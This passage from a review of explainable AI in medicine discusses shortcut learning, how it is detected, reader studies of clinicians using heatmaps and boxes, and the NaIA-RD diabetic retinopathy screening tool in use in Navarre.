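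Other methods start from a list of concepts that the model might wrongly rely on. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) divide the variation in a layer's internal values into shares explained by each listed concept, by the outcome and by none of them. For skin-cancer models, they added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to between 0 and 90% of the melanoma images. Across this range, the circle's share of the explained variation at the output rose from about 0 to 43%.

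They also tested a model whose training data did not contain the circle, using test data in which the circle and melanoma occurred together. Their method gave the circle less than 1%, whereas a linear probe, which checks whether a concept can be read from a layer, gave it up to 12%. When the list may be incomplete, a large unexplained share can help reveal a missing shortcut, but it can also mean that the network represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture.

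A model may rely on a signal that people cannot see, such as a patient's sex in a brain scan. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) ranks image regions by their average importance in three models: the one under test, one trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced model's ranking is, the tested model may be using sex as a shortcut. The correlations between rankings varied with how strongly sex and diagnosis were linked in the training data. The method needs no visible cue, but someone has to suspect that the model uses sex and have each patient's sex on record.

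### Shortcuts that have no location

A location map cannot show a shortcut that covers the whole image. Suppose a camera's tint adds 0.30 to the predicted probability of retinopathy in a 544-by-544-pixel photograph, and a 10-pixel microaneurysm adds 0.05. A method whose scores add up to the change in output might spread the 0.30 evenly over all 295,936 pixels, or about 0.000001 each. The microaneurysm's pixels would receive 0.005 each and look about 5,000 times brighter on the map, although the tint contributed six times as much to the prediction.

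Pahde and colleagues tested a similar case by brightening 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. When they brightened every test image, the false-positive rate rose from 0.07 to 0.58 for one network and from 0.12 to 0.97 for another. They considered this artefact impossible to localise in the image. Grouping the internal relevance scores separated the brightened images from the rest, but pictures of what individual units responded to did not make the cause clear. The attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested also did not reliably reveal background blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

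Heart rate causes the same difficulty on an ECG. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* warns that a network may learn it by accident if most examples of a condition have a similar rate. Because rate depends on the distance between beats, a map might highlight the QRS complexes and suggest that the network used their shape when it used only their spacing. In a discharge summary, the shortcut could be the length of the note or a missing heading, and software cannot highlight words that aren't there. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that attribution methods can also miss a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations.

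A shortcut can also overlap with the real evidence. If one clinic's software sharpens its photographs, haemorrhages will have crisper edges there, and a network could respond to the crispness. Its heatmap would mark the haemorrhages, as would that of a network that had learned to recognise bleeding. Similarly, a pacing spike lies so close to the QRS complex that a coarse heatmap would cover both.

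### Faults that explanations have found in real models

Researchers have used explanations to find shortcuts that nobody planted. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cites a study that used explanations to show that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease. Pahde and colleagues found that their skin-cancer network used rulers as evidence for melanoma and sticking plasters as evidence for harmless moles. Researchers already knew that the dataset contained these objects, which made the groups easier to interpret.

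The closest case to readmission is predicting discharge after spinal surgery. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, trained a clinical BERT model on notes from 1,956 operations to predict whether the patient would go home the next day. Patients did so after 438 of the operations. The researchers had filtered the notes by time, but "discharge" and "dc" still had some of the highest SHAP scores. Staff had already written their discharge plans in the notes, so the model could rely on those plans instead of evidence that the patient was ready to leave.

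Cho and colleagues masked such words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its probabilities became better calibrated, but it detected fewer next-day discharges and its AUROC did not consistently improve. They acknowledge that some masked words may have reflected legitimate planning. They masked a word only if it had a high SHAP score and appeared on a predefined list of discharge terms, so the procedure could confirm a suspected shortcut but would not have removed an unexpected one.

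The notes may have contained a wrong signal. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, they describe excluding only notes from the day before discharge onwards, so notes from several days after surgery could remain. A phrase such as "postoperative day 2" in those notes would reveal a long stay without using a discharge term. Elsewhere, they describe all the input as notes from the day of surgery, which would rule this out.

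ECG maps can also suggest that a network relies on the wrong signal without proving it. In several recordings where a network had missed LBBB or atrial fibrillation, Bender and colleagues found that the Integrated Gradients scores were concentrated on noise or slow baseline drift. These artefacts may have misled the network. But Integrated Gradients tends to give higher scores to large voltages, so drift could score highly even if it had no effect on the error. Removing the drift and rerunning the network would show whether it contributed to the error.

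*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding" in notes on chest X-rays. Adding the phrase to every note raised recall for "no finding" by 2.1% and lowered recall for "finding" by 2.2%. The classifier did use the phrase, but a list of highlighted words would not have shown that the average effect was small.

### Testing by site, device and patient group

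Developers can also look for shortcuts without using explanations, by measuring performance separately in each group of patients. Suppose a clinic's camera took 1,000 photographs, 400 of which show retinopathy, and a mobile unit's camera took another 1,000, of which 100 do. A model that only recognised the camera would detect 80% of the diseased eyes with a specificity of 60%, for an AUROC of 0.70. Within each camera's photographs, its AUROC would be 0.5. Developers could detect the fault this way even if the model recognised the camera by hue, which has no specific location in the image, and they would need only a record of which camera took each picture.

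*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific markers in X-rays. The same test could have exposed this reliance. The markers predicted pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals than at others, so they would have helped little within any one hospital.

Researchers have applied such comparisons to photographs and text. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022) compared how well algorithms judged whether photographs from seven camera models were good enough to grade. The photographs came from 4,852 people in a Thai screening programme. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) examines language models that extract drug use from clinical notes. It compares their false-positive rates on notes that do and do not record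 alcohol use or smoking, to see whether the models infer drug use from those habits.

Group testing can also miss a model's reliance on the wrong signal. Comparing hospitals would not reveal that a model relies on pacing spikes if every hospital treats people with pacemakers; the developer would have to compare patients with and without pacemakers. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* warns that even a single device can create a shortcut, because its signal drifts with age, repairs and software updates. If a study recruits its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, the drift will predict the disease, and only a comparison by date could separate the effects of drift and disease.

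Small groups give uncertain results. If a model detects 16 of 20 diseased eyes photographed with a rare camera, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 58 to 92%. A real drop in performance can also have several causes. For example, the rare camera may take blurrier pictures, which could lower performance even if the model has learned no shortcut. An explanation can help by suggesting what differs between the groups.

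Editing the input tests a suspected cause directly. A developer could erase the pacing spikes from some ECGs and add them to others, recolour retinal photographs to match another camera, or move the content of a discharge summary into another ward's template. If the predictions change, the model depends on the edited signal, even if a heatmap highlights something else. The edit must leave everything else intact. According to *RoentMod* (2025), image generators that edit chest X-rays from written instructions can introduce false features, and radiologists have not evaluated the results enough.

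## Experiments on clinicians who are shown explanations

An explanation can change a clinician's decision even if it misrepresents the model. To measure clinical usefulness, researchers run reader studies, in which clinicians interpret stored images or recordings with and without the explanation. The researchers can check each decision against a reference label and record how long it took.

### Separating the explanation from the prediction

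The most informative design has three arms. Clinicians see only the case in the first arm, the case and the model's prediction in the second, and both of these plus an explanation in the third. The difference between the first two arms measures the effect of the prediction, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the explanation.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. Explanations added only 0.8 percentage points to the score, so attributing the whole six-point gain to them would overstate their effect. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, cites a study of 240 patients in which an explainable prediction raised physicians'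 AUROC from 0.747 to 0.779. That comparison did not test the prediction alone, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

The arms also need to match in other respects. If everyone reads unaided first, practice may account for some of the later improvement. If the explanation screen also adds a confidence bar, the experiment tests the explanation and the bar together.

### A network that computes its prediction from the map

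Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, ran a three-arm study with a sparse BagNet, a convolutional network that uses its evidence map to calculate its prediction. They trained it on the Kaggle photographs to distinguish healthy eyes from eyes with any retinopathy, including grade 1.

The network divides a 512-by-512-pixel photograph into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each eight pixels from the next, or about 3,600 patches in total. It gives every patch an evidence score for each class, using no information from the rest of the picture. The scores for class $c$ form a map $A^c$ with $h$ by $w$ cells. The network averages each map and converts the averages into probabilities:

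$$z_c = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j} A^c_{ij}, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

With two classes, the log-odds of retinopathy equal the average difference between the two maps. A single microaneurysm usually falls inside about 16 overlapping patches. If each of those patches has a difference of 450 (an invented figure) and all others have zero, the average is 2, which gives an 88% probability of retinopathy.

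Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the size of the scores,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} + \lambda\sum_{i,j,c}\big|A^c_{ij}\big|,$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error. The penalty pushes most scores towards zero so that only a few patches stand out. The researchers chose $\lambda$ to make the map sparse with little loss of accuracy.

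The prediction is computed from the map, so the map shows which patches contributed without a separate attribution method that could misrepresent them. It doesn't show what the network responded to within a patch. Clinicians in the study saw only part of the map, shown as up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence for retinopathy. Like heatmaps, the boxes could therefore fail to reveal a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as a camera's tint.

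Three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 test photographs with mild or moderate retinopathy. A marked lesion appeared in 94.1% of the BagNet's boxes (the paper gives 96.0% elsewhere), compared with 65.6% of boxes drawn from guided backpropagation on a standard ResNet-50. The BagNet's figure was 97.0% for moderate retinopathy but only 78.3% for mild. On IDRiD, the external dataset with outlined lesions, the BagNet's figure was 80.4%, compared with 14.0% for guided backpropagation.

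The BagNet was somewhat less accurate than the ResNet-50 on the internal test set, with an AUROC of 0.904 against 0.935. Its sensitivity was 0.709 against 0.765, so it missed about 100 more of the 1,838 diseased eyes. It had the higher AUROC on four of ten outside collections and the lower on six. Djoumessi and colleagues expect the design to suit early retinopathy, which causes small, separate lesions, better than advanced disease that covers large parts of the retina.

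### Accuracy and speed with boxes around the evidence

Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, judged whether photographs showed retinopathy. Each arm used 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, eyes with mild retinopathy and eyes with moderate retinopathy. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was wrong on a quarter of each group. The table shows the share of correct decisions. The figures for moderate retinopathy are calculated from the other rows.

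| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.611 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Healthy | 0.567 | 0.842 | 0.817 |
| Mild retinopathy | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.733 |
| Moderate retinopathy | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.808 |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

This task was much harder than ordinary screening. Two thirds of the photographs showed retinopathy, so a reader who called every eye diseased would have had an accuracy of 0.667, higher than the ophthalmologists achieved unaided. Seeing the network's prediction raised their accuracy to about that of the network, 0.75. Adding the boxes raised it by another 0.028, or about 10 correct decisions in 360, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.711 to 0.800 with the prediction alone and 0.741 to 0.825 with the boxes added).

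On mild retinopathy, clinicians made 14 more correct decisions out of 120 with the boxes than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The boxes may still have helped, since a box can direct a reader to a microaneurysm a few pixels wide. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that explanations were most effective for difficult decisions. The significant result behind that conclusion (p = 0.0003) comes from comparing the boxes with unaided reading, so it includes the effect of the prediction.

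The evidence on speed is stronger. Readers took 4.2 seconds less per photograph with the boxes than with the prediction alone (p < 0.0001), which would save 70 minutes per 1,000 photographs. The prediction alone saved no time. However, the paper numbers the tasks from one to three and does not report randomizing their order, so practice may explain part of the saving. Readers may also have spent less time searching outside the boxes, which would be risky if the network had missed a lesion there.

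The three authors who took part had also marked the lesions for the precision test, so they may have been more familiar with such boxes, or more inclined to use them, than other ophthalmologists.

### Earlier experiments with retinal heatmaps

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment in which ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes on the full five-level scale. In the second arm, the ophthalmologists saw a bar chart of the model's predictions for the grades, and in the third they also saw an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

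Grading with heatmaps was more accurate for patients with retinopathy (p < 0.001) but less accurate for patients without it (p = 0.006), apparently compared with unaided reading. The errors on healthy eyes may have occurred because an attribution map always has a highest-scored area, even if the retina contains no lesion. For most cases, the heatmap and bar chart together were only as effective as the bar chart alone.

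Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) summarise the same experiment in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, with slightly different numbers (nine readers and 1,804 photographs). For diseased eyes, they report exact-grade accuracy of 47.5% unaided, 56.9% with the predicted grades and 61.5% with heatmaps as well, compared with 57.5% for the model alone. The heatmaps gave extra help with diseased eyes when the model was uncertain, with poor photographs, and with proliferative cases that had easily missed features such as scars from laser treatment.

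AI assistance slowed readers in the 2019 experiment, whereas the BagNet's boxes made readers faster. Choosing among five grades takes longer than deciding whether any lesion is present, and a few boxes may be quicker to check than a coloured map. Grading time fell as the 2019 experiment went on, most sharply with heatmaps, so unfamiliarity probably caused some of the delay.

*Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System* (Noriega, Meizner and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation in Mexico. Seventeen doctors training as retina specialists each judged whether 45 photographs showed retinopathy that needed referral. They read the first 15 unaided and the other 30 with one of two kinds of AI assistance, which alternated at random. Practice could therefore affect the comparison with unaided reading, but it should affect both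 kinds of assisted reading about equally.

The table below compares the three studies. "Positive" means moderate or worse retinopathy in the first two studies and any retinopathy in the third. The third study's sensitivities are calculated from the accuracy for each grade.

| Study | Measure | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayres and colleagues | Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
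| | Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Noriega and colleagues | Sensitivity | 87.3% | 93.3% | 91.5% |
| | Specificity | 86.8% | 89.3% | 79.0% |
| Djoumessi and colleagues | Sensitivity | 63.3% | 71.7% | 77.1% |
| | Specificity | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Specificity was lower with the explanation than with the prediction alone in all three studies. The differences in the first and third are small enough to be due to chance. In the Mexican study, specificity was about ten percentage points lower. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened needed referral, a drop of that size would send about 93 more people to a specialist unnecessarily.

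The Mexican system had a specificity of 90% on local patients, higher than the doctors who saw its explanations. About half or more of the doctors' false alarms were therefore probably on photographs that the system had correctly classified as not needing referral. The heatmap may have drawn attention to harmless marks. But this arm also displayed the system's level of confidence, and some doctors found the heatmaps useful but the confidence bar confusing. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the confidence bar.

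Heatmaps and boxes that mark evidence for disease could push readers towards a positive diagnosis in general, because they cannot mark an area as healthy. Researchers could test this by adding a study arm that also marks evidence against retinopathy.

### Ratings of ECG heatmaps

Clinicians can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, so their ratings of explanations should be measured separately from their accuracy. In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) had three clinicians rate maps for 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. The maps came from a network for detecting heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. The clinicians first judged each ECG without a map and then rated the map on a scale from −3 to +3.

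The average ratings for helpfulness (0.66) and clinical relevance (0.96) were only slightly positive. Confidence in the model's predictions was higher, at 1.71. The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads showed obvious ST-segment changes. Riek and colleagues attribute this partly to layers that combine information across the leads.

The unaided clinicians (AUROC 0.855) and the network (AUROC 0.872) performed about equally well. The study did not measure whether the maps improved the clinicians' diagnoses. With only three raters, one person's preferences could change the averages considerably.

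Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 medical-imaging studies and found that attribution maps were more often linked to favourable opinions than to clear benefits for decisions. They found more evidence that explanations showing similar examples or naming medical concepts improved both opinions and measured performance. They considered only eight of the studies to be at low risk of bias. They classified any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, which would include the sparse BagNet experiment.

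*Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) reports that clinicians mostly use ECG maps as reassurance and seldom change a patient's management because of them. Reassurance is helpful when the prediction is correct, but it can discourage clinicians from rechecking a wrong one.

In June 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues called for randomised ECG reader studies that compare predictions alone with predictions plus explanations. The studies would measure diagnostic accuracy, whether clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy, and how often clinicians override the model's errors. They also suggested comparing the two displays in clinical workflows to see whether the explanations change decisions about patient care.

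Baum, Wienkop and colleagues (2025) compared diagnostic accuracy on ECGs shown alone, with a written diagnosis, or with the relevant segments marked. The added support improved accuracy, but this design does not measure what markings add for a clinician who already has the diagnosis.

A registered experiment, *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, randomises physicians and medical students. Its planned outcomes include false positives, false negatives, time, requests for further tests and burnout. They also include how closely participants' estimates match the AI's and the share of participants' chosen leads that the explanation highlighted. These last two outcomes measure reliance and can increase even when participants are repeating the model's errors.

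### When the model is wrong

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $o$ the share of its wrong predictions that clinicians accept, and $u$ the share of its correct predictions that they reject. On a yes-or-no task, the clinicians' accuracy is

$$a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o).$$

Researchers need to report results for wrong predictions separately, because an explanation can raise clinicians' overall accuracy while leading them to miss more of the model's errors. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and clinicians reject 4% of its correct predictions and accept half of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 93.7%. A persuasive explanation might lead them to reject only 1% of the correct predictions but accept 80% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy would rise to about 95%, but they would catch only 20% of the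 model's errors instead of 50%.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured appropriate reliance in a study of ten sonographers who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but that average alone doesn't show whether they followed the model on the right cases.

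In the BagNet experiment, neither the predictions nor the boxes significantly changed clinicians' accuracy on photographs that the network had misclassified. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the network's errors did no harm. But each arm had only 15 such photographs, or 90 decisions, so a difference between two arms would need to be about 15 percentage points to reach significance. The study could easily have missed a smaller harm or benefit.

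The result for correctly classified photographs is also puzzling. The paper reports that the boxes improved accuracy on these photographs compared with the prediction alone (p < 0.0001). Yet the boxes added only about 10 correct decisions overall and barely changed accuracy on the misclassified photographs. A gain of about 10 in the 270 decisions on correctly classified photographs is too small to produce such a low p-value.

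A wrong prediction can be hard to reject when its box contains a real abnormality. Two clinicians examined 30 photographs that were labelled healthy but that the network had confidently classified as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as microaneurysms or exudates, although the clinicians judged them insufficient for a diagnosis. Some of the labels may have been wrong, because even one microaneurysm can qualify as grade 1.

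In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a larger experiment, which tested deliberately biased models, in the medical journal JAMA. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes its background. The trial randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease.

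Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and image-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, explanations reduced the loss of accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded). The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial did not show that explanations protect clinicians from biased models. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than without AI. Jabbour said the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand what the explanation means.

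A small echocardiography experiment had a worse result. Khan, Islam and colleagues (2026, *Abstracts from the British Society of Echocardiography annual meeting 2025*) asked eight trainee cardiologists to identify heart attacks from ultrasound videos. The trainees' accuracy was 77% without AI, and seeing the AI's predictions did not improve it. Adding Grad-CAM heatmaps lowered accuracy to 72% and specificity from 93.8% to 83.8% (p = 0.046). The estimate is uncertain because these specificities would correspond to 75 and 67 correct answers out of 80, a difference of eight false alarms among all the trainees. The effect was in the same direction as in the retinal studies.

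Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a model that had performed well on its original test data but was right on only 12 of 21 clinical X-ray examinations. In the study, 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers each assessed three examinations, seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap first and then the model's diagnosis. This feedback improved accuracy, except when the model was wrong or when students assessed examinations that showed disease or injury. Participants' reported trust in AI fell during the study. Because the heatmap always came first, the experiment does not measure what a heatmap would add after participants had seen the model's diagnosis.

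A clinician's expertise may also affect the result. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which annotated advice helped internal medicine and emergency doctors read chest X-rays significantly more accurately. Radiologists became more confident, but their accuracy improved only slightly and not significantly.

In 2026, Xuhai Xu and colleagues compared how primary care doctors and people without medical training used AI to assess pictures of skin lesions. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the displays included a prediction with its confidence, similar images, heatmaps and text from a language model. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that adding explanations could sometimes do more harm than good because people may find them too persuasive.

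### Measuring the effect on readmission decisions

A reader study of readmission scores would need to measure more than yes-or-no accuracy. The patient in the earlier example has a 55% chance of readmission, but the highlighted words suggest 80%. A clinician who estimated 55% and one who estimated 80% would both predict readmission, so they would receive the same accuracy score even though the explanation had misled the one who estimated 80%.

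Researchers could instead ask for a probability and calculate the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for readmission, 0 otherwise). If the true probability is $p$ and the clinician estimates $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Lower Brier scores are better. For this patient, an estimate of 55% has an expected score of 0.248 and an estimate of 80% has 0.310, so the exaggerated estimate would score worse. Even a perfect estimate would not score zero, because the outcome is uncertain.

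The study would also need an arm in which clinicians see only the risk score. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues used a comparable arm in a randomised experiment on language models' explanations, in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments. Some received a diagnosis without an explanation, while others received an explained answer or no AI support. For readmission, comparing clinicians who see only the score with those who also see an explanation would show whether highlighted phrases or written reasons improve their estimates more than the percentage alone does.

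A better estimate of readmission risk may not prevent a readmission. If a hospital can offer 20 home visits for every 100 patients it discharges, researchers would also need to record which patients the clinicians choose and whether the visits help them. Past cases can be used to test the estimates, because the clinicians in the study cannot change those outcomes. Testing the benefit to patients requires a prospective trial, in which a successful visit could prevent a readmission that the model correctly predicted.

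## Evidence from screening and readmission models in routine use

Hospitals that use these models every day can record what doctors do with the output when caring for real patients. However, hospitals usually introduce several features at once, so it is hard to tell which one changed the doctors' decisions.

### Circles on eye photographs in Navarre

The University Hospital of Navarre, in Spain, invites its patients with type 2 diabetes to have their eyes photographed every year. Four specially trained general practitioners (GPs) grade the photographs remotely. They should refer anyone with more than mild retinopathy, or with photographs too poor to grade, to an ophthalmologist, who decides whether the patient needs an in-person eye examination. Since July 2020, the GPs have seen a proposal from an AI tool called NaIA-RD before they look at the photographs. *Improving diabetic retinopathy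 screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital built the tool and what happened in the following three and a half years.

NaIA-RD uses three 34-layer ResNets. One selects the standard views, one judges image quality and one detects retinopathy that is more than mild. When the tool proposes referral because of retinopathy, it computes an Integrated Gradients map, clusters the marked pixels and circles each cluster on the photograph. It draws no circles when it proposes no referral. The developers chose this restriction because heatmaps had slowed graders in the experiment by Sayres and colleagues. It should also limit the false alarms that heatmaps can cause on healthy eyes, although the tool still draws circles on a healthy eye if it wrongly proposes referral for retinopathy.

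The circles omit most of the attribution map. They do not show which area scored highest, and they cannot mark evidence against referral. Pinto and colleagues write that the circles usually mark signs of retinopathy such as haemorrhages, but do not report how often, or whether altering the circled areas changes the prediction.

The tool also gives each case a score, which can look too certain. The retinopathy network proposes referral at a calibrated probability of 10% or more. The developers thought it would be confusing to recommend referral with a displayed probability of 10%, so they rescaled the probability $p$ to put the threshold at 0.5:

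$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\left(1+\dfrac{p-0.1}{0.9}\right) & \text{if } p > 0.1,\\[2ex] 0.5\left(1+\dfrac{p-0.1}{0.1}\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A patient with a 20% probability of referable retinopathy therefore gets a score of 0.56. The rescaling keeps patients in the right order, but a GP who reads the score as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk.

Before the launch, three ophthalmologists graded 489 eyes as a reference. Against their grades, NaIA-RD had a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 92.4%. For 122 screening decisions, the researchers also compared the tool with the GPs' unaided decisions. The GPs had referred only 43% of the patients who needed it (95% confidence interval 27 to 63%), while NaIA-RD would have referred 94%. Doctors who miss that many cases will find more by following an accurate tool, even if its circles are meaningless.

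### Decisions before and after the launch

The study compares 19,828 patients screened before the launch with 22,962 screened after it. The second figure equals the number of photograph sets the four GPs graded, so people who returned each year probably count more than once. For the earlier period, the researchers ran NaIA-RD on stored photographs to see what it would have proposed.

Agreement between the GPs and the tool, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.20 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023. The share of screenings that led to an in-person eye examination rose from 3.08% in 2018–2019 to 4.65% in 2022–2023, although the GPs referred 13.3% fewer patients. The table shows each GP's decisions after the launch.

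| GP | Sets of photographs | Referral proposals accepted | Non-referral proposals accepted | Patients referred | Examined in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23.4% | 99.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61.2% | 98.0% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 86.6% | 94.6% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29.1% | 98.5% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

All four GPs had the same display and drew their cases at random from the same population, yet GP 3 accepted referral proposals almost four times as often as GP 1. Any effect the circles had did not override differences in the GPs' habits or trust in the tool. For every 1,000 sets of photographs, GP 3 referred 229 more patients than GP 1, and 95 more had an examination in person. An ophthalmologist wanted a closer look at the patients examined in person, but they did not necessarily have serious disease. The study did not measure whether patients kept better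 sight.

GPs rejected about half of all referral proposals, or roughly 3,100. An ophthalmologist graded 328 of the rejected cases from 2020 and 2021 without knowing the earlier grades, and judged 306 of them (93%) referable. This suggests that the GPs were often wrong to reject the tool's advice. But the researchers had chosen cases in which the GP had seen mild retinopathy, because these were the hardest to judge, so the 93% does not apply to all rejected proposals, such as those for eyes in which the GP had seen no retinopathy. The figure also depends on one ophthalmologist's judgment. When the researchers compared each of the three reference ophthalmologists with the other two, sensitivity ranged from 78 to 93%.

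### A change in image quality at the same time

NaIA-RD launched when photographs were unusually poor, possibly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. By the tool's own measure, the share of ungradable cases rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, then fell to 7% in 2023. NaIA-RD therefore flagged about 35% of patients for referral in 2020 and 2021, but only 18% in 2023. The GPs did not refer more patients during the years of poor photographs, but instead started looking for lesions in photographs they would previously have considered ungradable.

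The acceptance rates are hard to interpret because a referral proposal could mean either "possible retinopathy", which came with circles, or "photograph too poor", which did not. The published rates combine the two, so a GP who ignored many warnings about image quality would have a low rate even if they found the circles persuasive.

The changes over time have the same problem. The rate of in-person examinations peaked at 9.29% in 2021, when poor photographs may have led ophthalmologists to call in more people. Comparing 2018–2019 with 2022–2023 avoids the worst years, but the photographs were better in 2023 than in any earlier year. Better photographs could explain some of the fall in referrals, and might also have helped GPs see lesions they would have missed earlier.

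Even with constant image quality, the study could not isolate the effect of the circles, because GPs received them together with the proposal, the score, a contrast-enhanced copy of each photograph and a patient list sortable by risk. The enhancement alone might reveal more lesions. In the paper's example, it makes two haemorrhages near the centre of the retina easier to see. The software also writes the clinical report when a GP accepts the proposal, which gives a busy doctor a reason to agree regardless of what the circles show. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that without a control group they cannot attribute the improvement to NaIA-RD as a whole, and there is even less evidence that the circles caused it.

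### Devices that decide without a reader

NaIA-RD draws its circles for a person reading the images, but an autonomous device works without that person. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, analyses photographs taken in a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first such device that the US regulator authorised for use without a clinician interpreting the images. A heatmap would have no trained reader when the device makes its decision. It could still help the specialist who receives the referral or an engineer investigating errors, but it could not help anyone catch a missed lesion if nobody looks at the photographs of patients with a negative result.

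The case for such a device therefore depends mainly on its measured accuracy. Pinto and colleagues compare NaIA-RD with minimum targets that the developers of a screening device had discussed with the US regulator. Those targets, a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 82.5%, do not cover explanation. The Navarre hospital examined six products with European approval, including IDx-DR, EyeArt and SELENA+, and found that few provided interpretable results. That comparison used only public information from before 2024, and the researchers warn against using it as a buying guide.

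Algorithms can be much less accurate in routine use than in the trials that support their approval. Pinto and colleagues cite a comparison of seven algorithms already in clinical use, whose sensitivities ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. A clinic using the least sensitive one would miss almost half of the patients who needed referral, and staff could not use heatmaps to find these missed cases unless they checked the negative results.

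The Navarre researchers propose letting NaIA-RD do the first level of screening alone. It would send 1.84 times as many cases to ophthalmologists, but the total number of reviews of photograph sets by doctors would fall by a factor of about 4.3. They argue that this would be safe because GPs referred only 180 patients against the tool's advice, and none turned out to have sight-threatening retinopathy. The one case recorded as severe appeared to be a data error.

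The count of 180 does not fit the agreement rates, which imply about 310 such referrals. The grades listed for the 180 cases also add up to 194. More importantly, this check can find only errors that a GP noticed. When the tool proposed no referral, the GPs saw its opinion first and had no circles to direct their attention, and they accepted 98% of these proposals. If both the tool and the GP missed a lesion, the patient would count as a correct negative. In the reference set, where ophthalmologists graded every eye independently, NaIA-RD missed about 10 of the 135 eyes that needed referral.

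### NYUTron and the discharge note

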